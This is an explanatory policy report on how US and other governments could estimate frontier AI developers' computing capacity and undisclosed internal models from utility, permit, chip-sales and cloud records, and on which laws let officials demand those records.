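# What electricity, permit, chip and cloud records tell a government about AI capability at home

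## What the records are and what they are asked to prove

Training an advanced AI model, which means running the computation that produces it, takes large amounts of electricity, building space and specialised chips. A company has to apply for, buy or rent these, and most such transactions leave a record with another organisation, such as a utility, permit office, chip vendor or cloud company. Analysts use these records to estimate how much computing power a company has access to, and some also estimate what its AI models can do.

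A government has reason to try this with companies in its own country, because the models a company sells may not be the best it has. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expected the most advanced systems to exist first in that form. Reporting from late 2026 supports this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, both frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models of their time. These people say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have put on sale. The sources are unnamed, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased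 research version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Users, critics and testers can examine a product on the market, but not a model that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 analysis, points out that governments learn of such a model only when the company chooses to tell them. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One thought that companies would train a large model, hold it back, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs. The products on sale would then be a poor guide to the large model. Some laws provide for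 confidential reports to regulators, but as of October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Where a company does not report, officials have the traces of its operations, such as electricity, permit, chip and cloud records.

### Four kinds of record

Electricity records begin with the interconnection request, an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new user, which a company may file years before a site opens. Once the site is running, the utility's meter records how much electricity it draws, which may differ from what the company planned. Utilities know their own sales well. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity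 use is soaring*. The federal government knows much less. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, proposed its first annual survey of all data centers above one megawatt only on November 27, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and would publish the results only in aggregate.

Permits are issued before and during construction, and local authorities hold them. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on the inputs to AI, relies on these documents together with satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. Permits give a fair amount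 of warning, since the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity, enough for about a million American homes.

Chip sales come later, when a building is nearly ready. Both the vendor and the buyer record the transaction, and Epoch AI assumes the chips start work about three months after the sale. Nvidia is the best-known vendor, but its sales records would leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

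Cloud records come last, on the day of use. A cloud company rents out computers in its data centers and records how heavily each client uses them and how much network traffic the client generates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so a permit or chip invoice for a rented site may name the landlord instead of the developer. The cloud account is the record most likely to show which company used a given amount of computing.

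### The chain of inference

An official has to infer a model's abilities from these records in steps, because none of the records includes them. The power supply limits how many chips can run. Chips running for a given time perform a certain number of arithmetic operations. The operations used in training produce a model with some level of capability.

Suppose a utility supplies a site with 140 megawatts (MW) at full load. If cooling, lighting and electrical losses take 40 MW, the computers get the other 100 MW, which is the site's IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, so this site's PUE is 1.4. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 at peak load for most sites and 1.2 for those of the largest cloud companies. Operators usually quote an annual average, such as Google's 1.09 for 2025. The peak figure is somewhat higher because hot days demand more cooling,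 so the two are not interchangeable.

The AI chips do not get all of the 100 MW either, because their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and further equipment connects the servers. For a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 to cover the equipment between servers. A chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for about 1,740 watts of IT power, so the site can power about 57,000 of them. Only about 41 percent of the electricity that enters the site reaches the chips.

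A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as adding 1.5 to 2.25. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If each chip at the invented site runs twice as fast as an H100, the 57,000 chips count as 114,000 H100-equivalents.

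At full speed for 90 days, the site's chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. No training run reaches full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, reaches 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. At those rates, the site would perform between 2.6 × 10^26 and 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

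The calculation also works in reverse. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of computing equipment and multiplies by the electricity each device uses to project that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. An official with both sales and utility records can calculate in both directions and check whether the results agree.

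Every step up to this point multiplies by a factor that an engineer can measure or look up, even if the factor is uncertain. But no published constant converts FLOP into capability, and the relation between them changes whenever developers find better methods.

### Computing that exists, its use, and the model that results

How much computing exists, what a company used it for, and what the resulting model can do are separate questions, and people can easily mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to another.

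Outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI computing fairly well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and a later Epoch AI estimate is around 20 million. Any one developer's share is harder to estimate. OpenAI has disclosed computing capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but outsiders do not know how it divides them among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

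Even a precise figure for a developer's computing capacity doesn't show how the developer used it. AI companies use computing mainly for training, experiments and inference. A training run produces a finished model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI likely trained on a cluster of 25,000 chips. Experiments test ideas at various scales before the company commits to a full-size run, and this category also includes related work such as generating synthetic training data. Inference is running a finished model to get answers from it. Current models produce about 100 words per second, so a 1,000-word reply takes about ten seconds.

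Final training runs can be a small part of an AI company's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of this, around 7 percent of the total, paid for the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu find a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 12.3 percent of research and development spending on computing at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

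The estimates count final training runs only for models that the public knows about. The training of an undisclosed model would fall into the large remainder along with experiments, and annual spending totals would not distinguish the two.

The size of a training run is an input to a model's capability, not a measure of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for the earlier GPT-4.5, although the company had historically scaled up by about a hundred times with each full generation. An official who ranked the two models' capability by training FLOP would have put them in the wrong order.

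### Too big to hide, or too loosely tied to size

Analysts disagree about how much such records can prove, specifically whether an official who finds no very large training run can conclude that no very capable model exists.

On one view, large AI development is too big to hide. Dense racks of AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and a gigawatt site involves thousands of construction workers from many firms. Epoch AI therefore thinks the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, does not quite fit. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that splitting a training run across several smaller sites would do little to help a company hide it, because only about a dozen companies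 own enough chips, governments can follow their purchases, and the cable-laying needed to join the sites is hard to miss. According to the same article, though, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, needs less communication between chips and could make dispersal easier. Public sources are also incomplete, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval from 30 to 78 percent. A government that can demand utility and vendor records should do better at home. But this view establishes only that sites are hard to hide, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

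The opposing view is that the amount of computing power a developer has is a poor guide to how capable its models are. GPT-5 is one piece of evidence. Another is that a company that learns from a leader what works can skip much of the expensive experimentation and, as Denain and Wu argue, replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their figures support this only weakly. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are a small sample. A finished model may also need far less computing power to run than it took to train, so a small site can host a capable one. Still, GPT-5 does not show that size has stopped mattering. OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, the year GPT-5 came out, and Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again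 because the company had much more computing power than its latest runs had used. A modest training run is therefore poor evidence that a company's best model is modest, particularly when the company has the chips for a much larger run.

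## Which records a government can demand

Researchers outside government can use only the records that companies and local offices publish. A government can order people to hand over records if a statute gives an agency that power. The United States has several such statutes, but Congress wrote most of them for energy planning, clean air or national defense, and each limits who may see the records and for what purpose. For example, a federal statistician may know exactly how much electricity a company uses, but the law forbids him to tell an official who is investigating that company.

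### Energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has the widest power on paper. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) traces it to the 1973 oil embargo, when federal officials discovered that they had no credible energy figures because they relied on voluntary industry reports. The U.S. Code now requires anyone engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the EIA's administrator the reports, records and documents that the administrator prescribes by regulation or order. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley quoted this provision to the administrator in a March 2026 letter and urged him to use it on data centers (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

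The agency has found the power hard to use. It tested a data center survey on 50 sites and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which cites the agency's 2021 account of the trial. Some sites never answered, others sent incomplete forms, and some turned out not to be data centers.

In 2024 the EIA tried a more forceful survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are also warehouses full of power-hungry chips. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a notice, take comments and get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, a process that takes months. The Act also protects anyone who ignores a survey that lacks valid approval. The EIA asked for emergency approval and began at once. Miners sued, calling the survey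 rushed and invasive (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*). The agency stopped collecting data and, in an agreement filed with a federal court in Texas, promised to destroy what it had collected.

The case ended in an agreement, so it left open whether the EIA may compel such answers after following the ordinary procedure. It also showed that the quick procedure can easily fail, so an official who needs figures within weeks is unlikely to get them from an energy survey.

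The EIA moved more cautiously with data centers, launching three voluntary pilots in March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It used web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center in the region. A company could decline or choose which site to report on. This makes the sample nearly useless for finding an undisclosed cluster of chips, although the pilots may teach the agency which questions operators can answer.

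The questions were fairly good. In an April 9 letter to Senator Warren, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey listed annual electricity consumption, floor area, PUE, server metrics and behind-the-meter power, which a site generates for itself and the utility's meter does not record. EIA (2026) gave each location its own subset of the questions, so no respondent received the full list. Abbey planned a second round in at least three more states, expected to finish both rounds by September 30, and said that a mandatory national survey would follow.

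The agency proposed that survey, Form EIA-872, in November. It would cover about 1,400 data centers, and Voltgrid News calculates that each would need about 8.7 hours a year to fill it in. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, after which the form needs approval from the budget office. The EIA intends to run the first survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. Despite Abbey's promise in April, the notice leaves open whether companies will have to reply, and it does not list the questions.

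The choice of questions matters because an annual total does not distinguish a site that ran at full capacity for three months and then idled from one that ran at a quarter of its capacity all year. Warren and Hawley wanted hourly and peak consumption, with AI servers reported separately from ordinary cloud computing. Maksimov would have operators separate training from inference, which would bring an energy form very close to a survey of how much computation went into new models.

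Electricity sellers provide a second energy record. Utilities already report their annual sales to the EIA on Form 861, but the form divides customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so it doesn't show sales to data centers separately. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act directs the EIA to make utilities report those sales separately. The president signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

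Utilities must file Form 861, and the EIA publishes the results for each utility. Dominion serves many data centers, so the new line will show only their combined consumption. For a small rural utility with a single data center, the line would in effect reveal that site's annual consumption, unless the agency withholds the figure. The new line therefore gives outsiders information that the data center survey will not, although it omits any power that a site generates for itself.

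### Answers that only statisticians may use

The EIA proposes to collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which lets an agency promise respondents that it will use their answers only for statistical purposes. The agency then cannot use them for administration, regulation or law enforcement, and an employee who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer commits a felony that carries up to five years in prison.

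Suppose the Commerce Department suspects a frontier developer of running a much larger cluster than it admits to. If the developer has filled in Form EIA-872, the EIA holds the site's electricity consumption but is not allowed to share it with the Commerce Department, so the investigator can see only the published totals. Those totals can still help if officials can use other sources to account for most of a state's data center electricity use, because the remainder is then a rough upper limit on what they have missed.

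Congress did not make this protection automatic. In some other surveys, the EIA warns companies that it must give their data to other federal agencies on request, for official uses that include regulation and law enforcement. It could in principle have applied that rule to data centers, but it has a good reason not to, since companies answer more fully and honestly when their answers cannot be used against them. As a result, a survey that can reach nearly every large site in the country will not identify any of them to officials who might want to act.

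### Grid and air regulators

Electricity regulators want site-level data mainly because they fear that a large data center will drop off the grid without warning and destabilise it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about such loads on May 4, 2026. Maksimov notes that the first action NERC urged was to collect detailed information on them.

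*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒 that draws on an American legal publication, says the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM's territory to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. PJM operates the grid for much of the mid-Atlantic, including Northern Virginia. NERC has also proposed a reliability standard for computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

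A register like this gives names, locations and sizes, which is a good start for an official who does not know where to look. However, a site just too small for the register's 50-megawatt floor could host a training run near the size at which several laws begin to apply. On the same assumptions as the 140-megawatt example above, a 50-megawatt site holds about 41,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform between roughly 1 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

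The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a more aggressive power under Section 114 of the Clean Air Act. It can require the owner of an emissions source to keep records, install monitors and answer questions, and can use the results to enforce the law. It must protect trade secrets, but emissions data are always public. In 2023 five senators and three representatives urged the EPA to use Section 114 to force cryptocurrency miners to disclose their energy use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

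For AI, Section 114 is most useful when a developer generates its own electricity, because the utility's meter then records little of what the site uses. Gas turbines that power chips on the developer's own land burn fuel and emit nitrogen oxides, so the EPA can ask how long and how hard they ran. This authority does not extend to the chips. It is also much less useful for a site that takes all its electricity from the grid, where the only emissions come from backup generators that seldom run.

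### The order that asked for training computation

Only one federal scheme has tried to make developers report their training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president survey the industries that national defense depends on. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very large models and companies that owned very large computing clusters.

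Until the department wrote its own definitions, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. In the same period, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

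At the H100 speed that Epoch AI uses, 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 50,000 chips. That speed is for calculations with 8-bit numbers. An H100 is only half as fast with the 16-bit numbers that many developers have used for training, which would put the threshold at about 100,000 chips. The order did not specify a number format, so it was unclear whether a cluster of 70,000 H100s would have exceeded the threshold.

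The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, ran a pilot survey in 2024 and then proposed a permanent rule that September. According to FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*, the records companies would have supplied included information on how each model was trained and developed, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The bureau said it had learned from the pilot that this information would be "vital" for making sure that models and clusters are safe and secure.

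The proposed rule kept the 10^26 and 10^20 figures and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported every quarter, including any training runs and cluster purchases planned for the next six months. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies were then above the thresholds. For an official interested in capability, these reports would have been far more useful than any electricity bill, because they would have named the developer and the run, and arrived before the training instead of a year after it.

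The government could also have used the reports to check on individual companies. The Defense Production Act restricts the publication of confidential business information but does not limit the government to statistical uses, so officials could have compared a company's report with its chip purchases and asked about any gap. The weakness was the legal basis, because Congress designed these surveys to assess the defense industry, and no court has decided whether they can support indefinite quarterly reporting on commercial software.

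President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule. A later president could revive it without a new statute as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, most of which expires periodically.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, relies on a classified test of what a model can do and on voluntary access, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report training runs based on their size. The capability test is the better measurement because it examines the model directly instead of inferring its capability from FLOP. But the government cannot test a model until someone provides it. Under the 2023 order, a company that kept a model to itself would still have had to report the training run. The 2026 order gives officials no comparable way to learn that the model exists if the company does not volunteer it.

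### Laws that begin at a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The drafters reasoned that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will meet the threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation of the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and supply it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

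On these points the Act requires more than any American law, but its most important gap here concerns models that developers use only internally. Its duties apply to models on the European market, and its recitals exclude a developer's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A frontier developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model it uses only for its own research.

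California, New York and Illinois have also tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months.

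The duty to report on internal use is unusual because it covers models the public has never seen. It gives the state a company's opinion of the danger, but the law doesn't require developers to report the size of a run in FLOP. Each developer works out for itself whether it is above the threshold for reporting. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the state may use what it learns against the company.

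New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under either state's law, an official who wanted to verify that a company had correctly placed itself below the threshold would need other records, such as electricity, chip and cloud data.

The laws also differ in which computation they count. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission's guidelines also include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer that uses a lot of computation for synthetic data could therefore report a larger number to the Commission than it needs to calculate under California law for the same model.

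### Subpoenas

The utility's own files hold the most informative electricity record, and a government can obtain it by subpoena. Many agencies can issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval beforehand. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

The leading case on electricity records is *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012. The Drug Enforcement Administration had demanded the consumption records of three homes from Golden Valley, a cooperative utility in Alaska, because it suspected the occupants of growing marijuana under lamps. The utility objected that it had promised to keep customers' records confidential. The court sided with the government. It held that the records were relevant to the investigation, and that customers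 had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because they were the utility's business records. The judges said that a company's promise of confidentiality might matter more for other kinds of records.

Six years later, the Seventh Circuit gave more protection to finer-grained data. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which owns its electric utility, had installed smart meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, the court held that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment because they reveal what people do inside their homes. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that its conclusion could change if the city collected data at shorter intervals or gave the police easier access.

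Neither ruling involved a data center, and courts protect a company's premises less than a home. A developer might still cite Naperville to argue that readings taken every few seconds deserve more protection than a monthly bill because they can reveal what the chips are doing, but its case would be weaker than the residents' was. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let an agency demand a company's records just to check that the company is obeying the law, provided that the demand is within the agency's authority, is not too vague and seeks relevant information.

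The hard part for an agency is finding legal authority to demand the records. In Golden Valley, a drug law gave investigators both the power to subpoena and a crime to investigate. No federal statute limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to declare one, so an agency that wants a data center's load records has to tie its request to some other law. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena a chip vendor's records to enforce export controls, but an American company that buys chips and runs them in the United States normally doesn't violate those controls.

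The Federal Trade Commission can avoid this difficulty because Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports on their business without alleging that they broke any law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and gave them 45 days to respond. Its staff published a report a year later. The commission may use what it learns in later enforcement, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. These partnerships often include commitments to buy computing power, so the commission could use the same kind of order to ask how much a developer has rented and where.

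A 6(b) order can produce documents within a couple of months, and a subpoena to a cooperative utility may work faster. A utility that resists can take much longer, as in Alaska, where the dispute went to an appeals court. Officials can send these demands only to companies they have already identified, but surveys and registers can find others.

Malaysia has attracted many foreign data centers, and its plan of November 2026 would make data centers disclose both their chip imports and their power use. A government with both figures for the same site could check whether the electricity is enough to run the chips that the operator says it imported, and whether the site uses power that those chips do not account for. In the United States, vendors have the chip sales records, and utilities or the EIA have the electricity records. The statistical confidentiality rule would keep an investigator from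 comparing a site's survey answers with its chip purchases.

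## Reading electricity records

The interconnection request is the earliest electricity record an official can use, and also the least reliable. In summer 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, was tracking requests from large users for about 474 gigawatts (GW). Data centers accounted for roughly 90 percent of that, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a state senate committee. The 474 GW total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*).

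At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computers needed roughly 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the power requested for data centers in Texas could run about 390 million H100-equivalents, while the whole world has about 20 million.

### What a request contains

An applicant in Texas gives its project details on a Load Information Form, which includes a Load Commissioning Plan, according to ERCOT (2025). The plan records how many megawatts the site may draw each year, currently from 2028 to 2032. The applicant also submits a dynamic model, a mathematical description of how the site's equipment would respond to changes in grid voltage or frequency.

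Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, also requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, and prove that they control the site (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT checks a sample of applicants, who must produce documents such as land agreements, construction contracts, purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, and agreements with end users.

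The end-user agreements are probably the most useful of these documents for an official interested in AI, because they would name the company that intends to use the computers even when the applicant is its landlord.

Texas went further in August 2026, when Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The survey had more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of the projects answered (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish their individual answers on topics such as energy use and location. By December 3, only six projects had said they were willing. ERCOT attributed this partly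 to worries about exact locations and offered to publish only the county, but it will not release a list of the projects that refuse. Texas officials therefore have a much better record than the public, and a federal official would have to ask the state for it.

### Why the queue overstates what companies will build

ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It then more than doubled in seven months, reaching 474 GW by June 2026. No construction industry grows that fast, so much of the increase probably comes from companies that request power in several places but plan to build in only one. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls these requests "phantom" loads. According to Kern, Thomas Gleeson, chair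 of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, has said that much of the load will never arrive.

Most of the capacity in the queue was still at an early stage in April 2026. ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of requests for connection by 2033. Projects totalling 321 GW had not submitted any of the required studies, 93.7 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met the planning requirements. ERCOT had approved another 3.2 GW that was not yet operating. Only 5.9 GW, or 1.3 percent of the total, was running. That figure slightly overstates the sites' combined peak, because ERCOT adds up the highest consumption each site has ever reached, and the sites did not all peak at the same moment (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026). It also covers large users of every kind, not only data centers.

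ERCOT now studies requests from projects of 75 megawatts (MW) or more in batches. A project enters the first batch only if it has completed certain earlier studies and its utility holds a financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. By late July about 205 GW qualified on a preliminary count, while 315 projects totalling 274 GW had no qualifying study. The most mature class, which ERCOT expects to serve in full without further study, came to about 65 GW, more than two-thirds of the entire grid's record demand of a little over 90 GW.

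The security is too small to stop a frontier developer from requesting more power than it plans to use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus cluster needed about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. The security for 300 MW would be $15 million, about 0.2 percent of the hardware cost. That may deter a land speculator, but an AI company could easily reserve power at three sites and build on one. The duty to disclose duplicate requests doesn't solve this, because it covers only requests within Texas, and a company may also have applied in Ohio and Virginia. An official who added up one company's requests across the country would probably overestimate its plans by a wide margin.

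### How much of the requested power sites have drawn

ERCOT found that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8 percent of the power they had requested (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025, *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*). Large new users of all kinds connected about 220 days late on average.

The 49.8 percent factor very likely comes from a few data centers that were running in February 2025. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) gives figures for these sites, leaving out those on most municipal and cooperative systems. They had approval for 2,805 MW, and the highest load ERCOT had observed from them was 1,397 MW, or 49.8 percent of that. If this is the source, the factor describes sites that did connect and doesn't measure the chance that a request leads to a site at all. Some of these sites may also have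 been only partly full, in which case they will use a larger share of their approved load as more servers arrive.

A second factor applies to projects without a signed contract. ERCOT must include these in its planning if an officer of the local utility attests to them in a letter. Of the load due under such letters in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the two factors, so a 100 MW data center request backed only by a letter counts as 27.6 MW. This may discount some projects twice, because any data centers among the letter projects would already have lowered the 55.4 percent by using only about half the power they requested.

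Even the harsher factor, 27.6 percent, gives an implausible result when applied to the whole queue. Data centers make up about 427 of the 474 GW, and 27.6 percent of that is 118 GW, more than the Texas grid has ever delivered at once. The factors are based on an earlier and more serious group of applicants. The Texas regulator had the same problem in June 2026, when it needed a forecast for planning. According to ERCOT (2026), the utilities' submissions implied a peak of 368 GW in 2032, which few people in the industry found credible. ERCOT offered two replacements: an updated rate based on how many projects had connected on time, and the load of the most mature projects in the first batch. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT argued that the second was a firmer starting point, and the commission agreed.

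A single site is easier to judge than a queue. Its approved megawatts are the most it can draw from the grid. Once construction is under way, half the requested megawatts is a reasonable first guess at its load, which the official should replace with a meter reading as soon as there is one.

### From the meter to the chips

A site's electricity meter records demand, which is the power drawn at a given moment, in megawatts, and energy, which is the total over time, in megawatt-hours. Peak demand is the better guide to how many chips a site has, because every chip working at that moment contributed to it. Energy helps to show how long the chips worked. The peak gives a lower limit on the equipment installed, since some of it may have been idle. In Texas the approved amount and the highest reading have differed by a factor of two, so an official who has both can already place the site between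 the two figures.

Suppose a company requests 280 MW and the finished site's highest reading is half that, 140 MW, as in the example above. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 100 MW of that is IT power. The Congressional Research Service describes IT equipment as using roughly half or more of a data center's electricity, and gives a PUE of 2 as typical of a server room smaller than 150 square feet. A PUE of 2 would leave only 70 MW for computing at the same site, so a figure meant for data centers in general will underestimate the IT power of a large AI site.

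The last step is to divide IT power by the power each H100-equivalent needs. One way to find that figure is to look up the chip's power and add that of the rest of the server, but this requires knowing which chips are installed. Another is to use the average for a developer whose power and chips are at least roughly known. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power over several years, and Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's chips for the same dates.

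| End of year | OpenAI's disclosed power | Epoch AI's estimate, H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated by division. For 2025, 1.9 billion watts divided by 1.743 million is 1,090 watts. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that year corresponds to 870 to 1,520 watts.

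Epoch AI estimated the computing speed from the disclosed power by assuming which chips OpenAI was using, so these ratios reflect that assumption and are not independent measurements. If the cloud companies gave OpenAI more old chips than Epoch AI assumed, the true ratio is higher. Rounding in the early disclosures adds error, since 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

Two outside figures suggest that the assumptions are roughly right. Colossus had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips on about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to OpenAI's ratio at the end of 2024. Pilz and colleagues also find that the computing speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. That is a factor of 1.80 over two years, and OpenAI's ratio improved by a factor of 1.78 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence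 than it looks, because Epoch AI researchers worked on both estimates.

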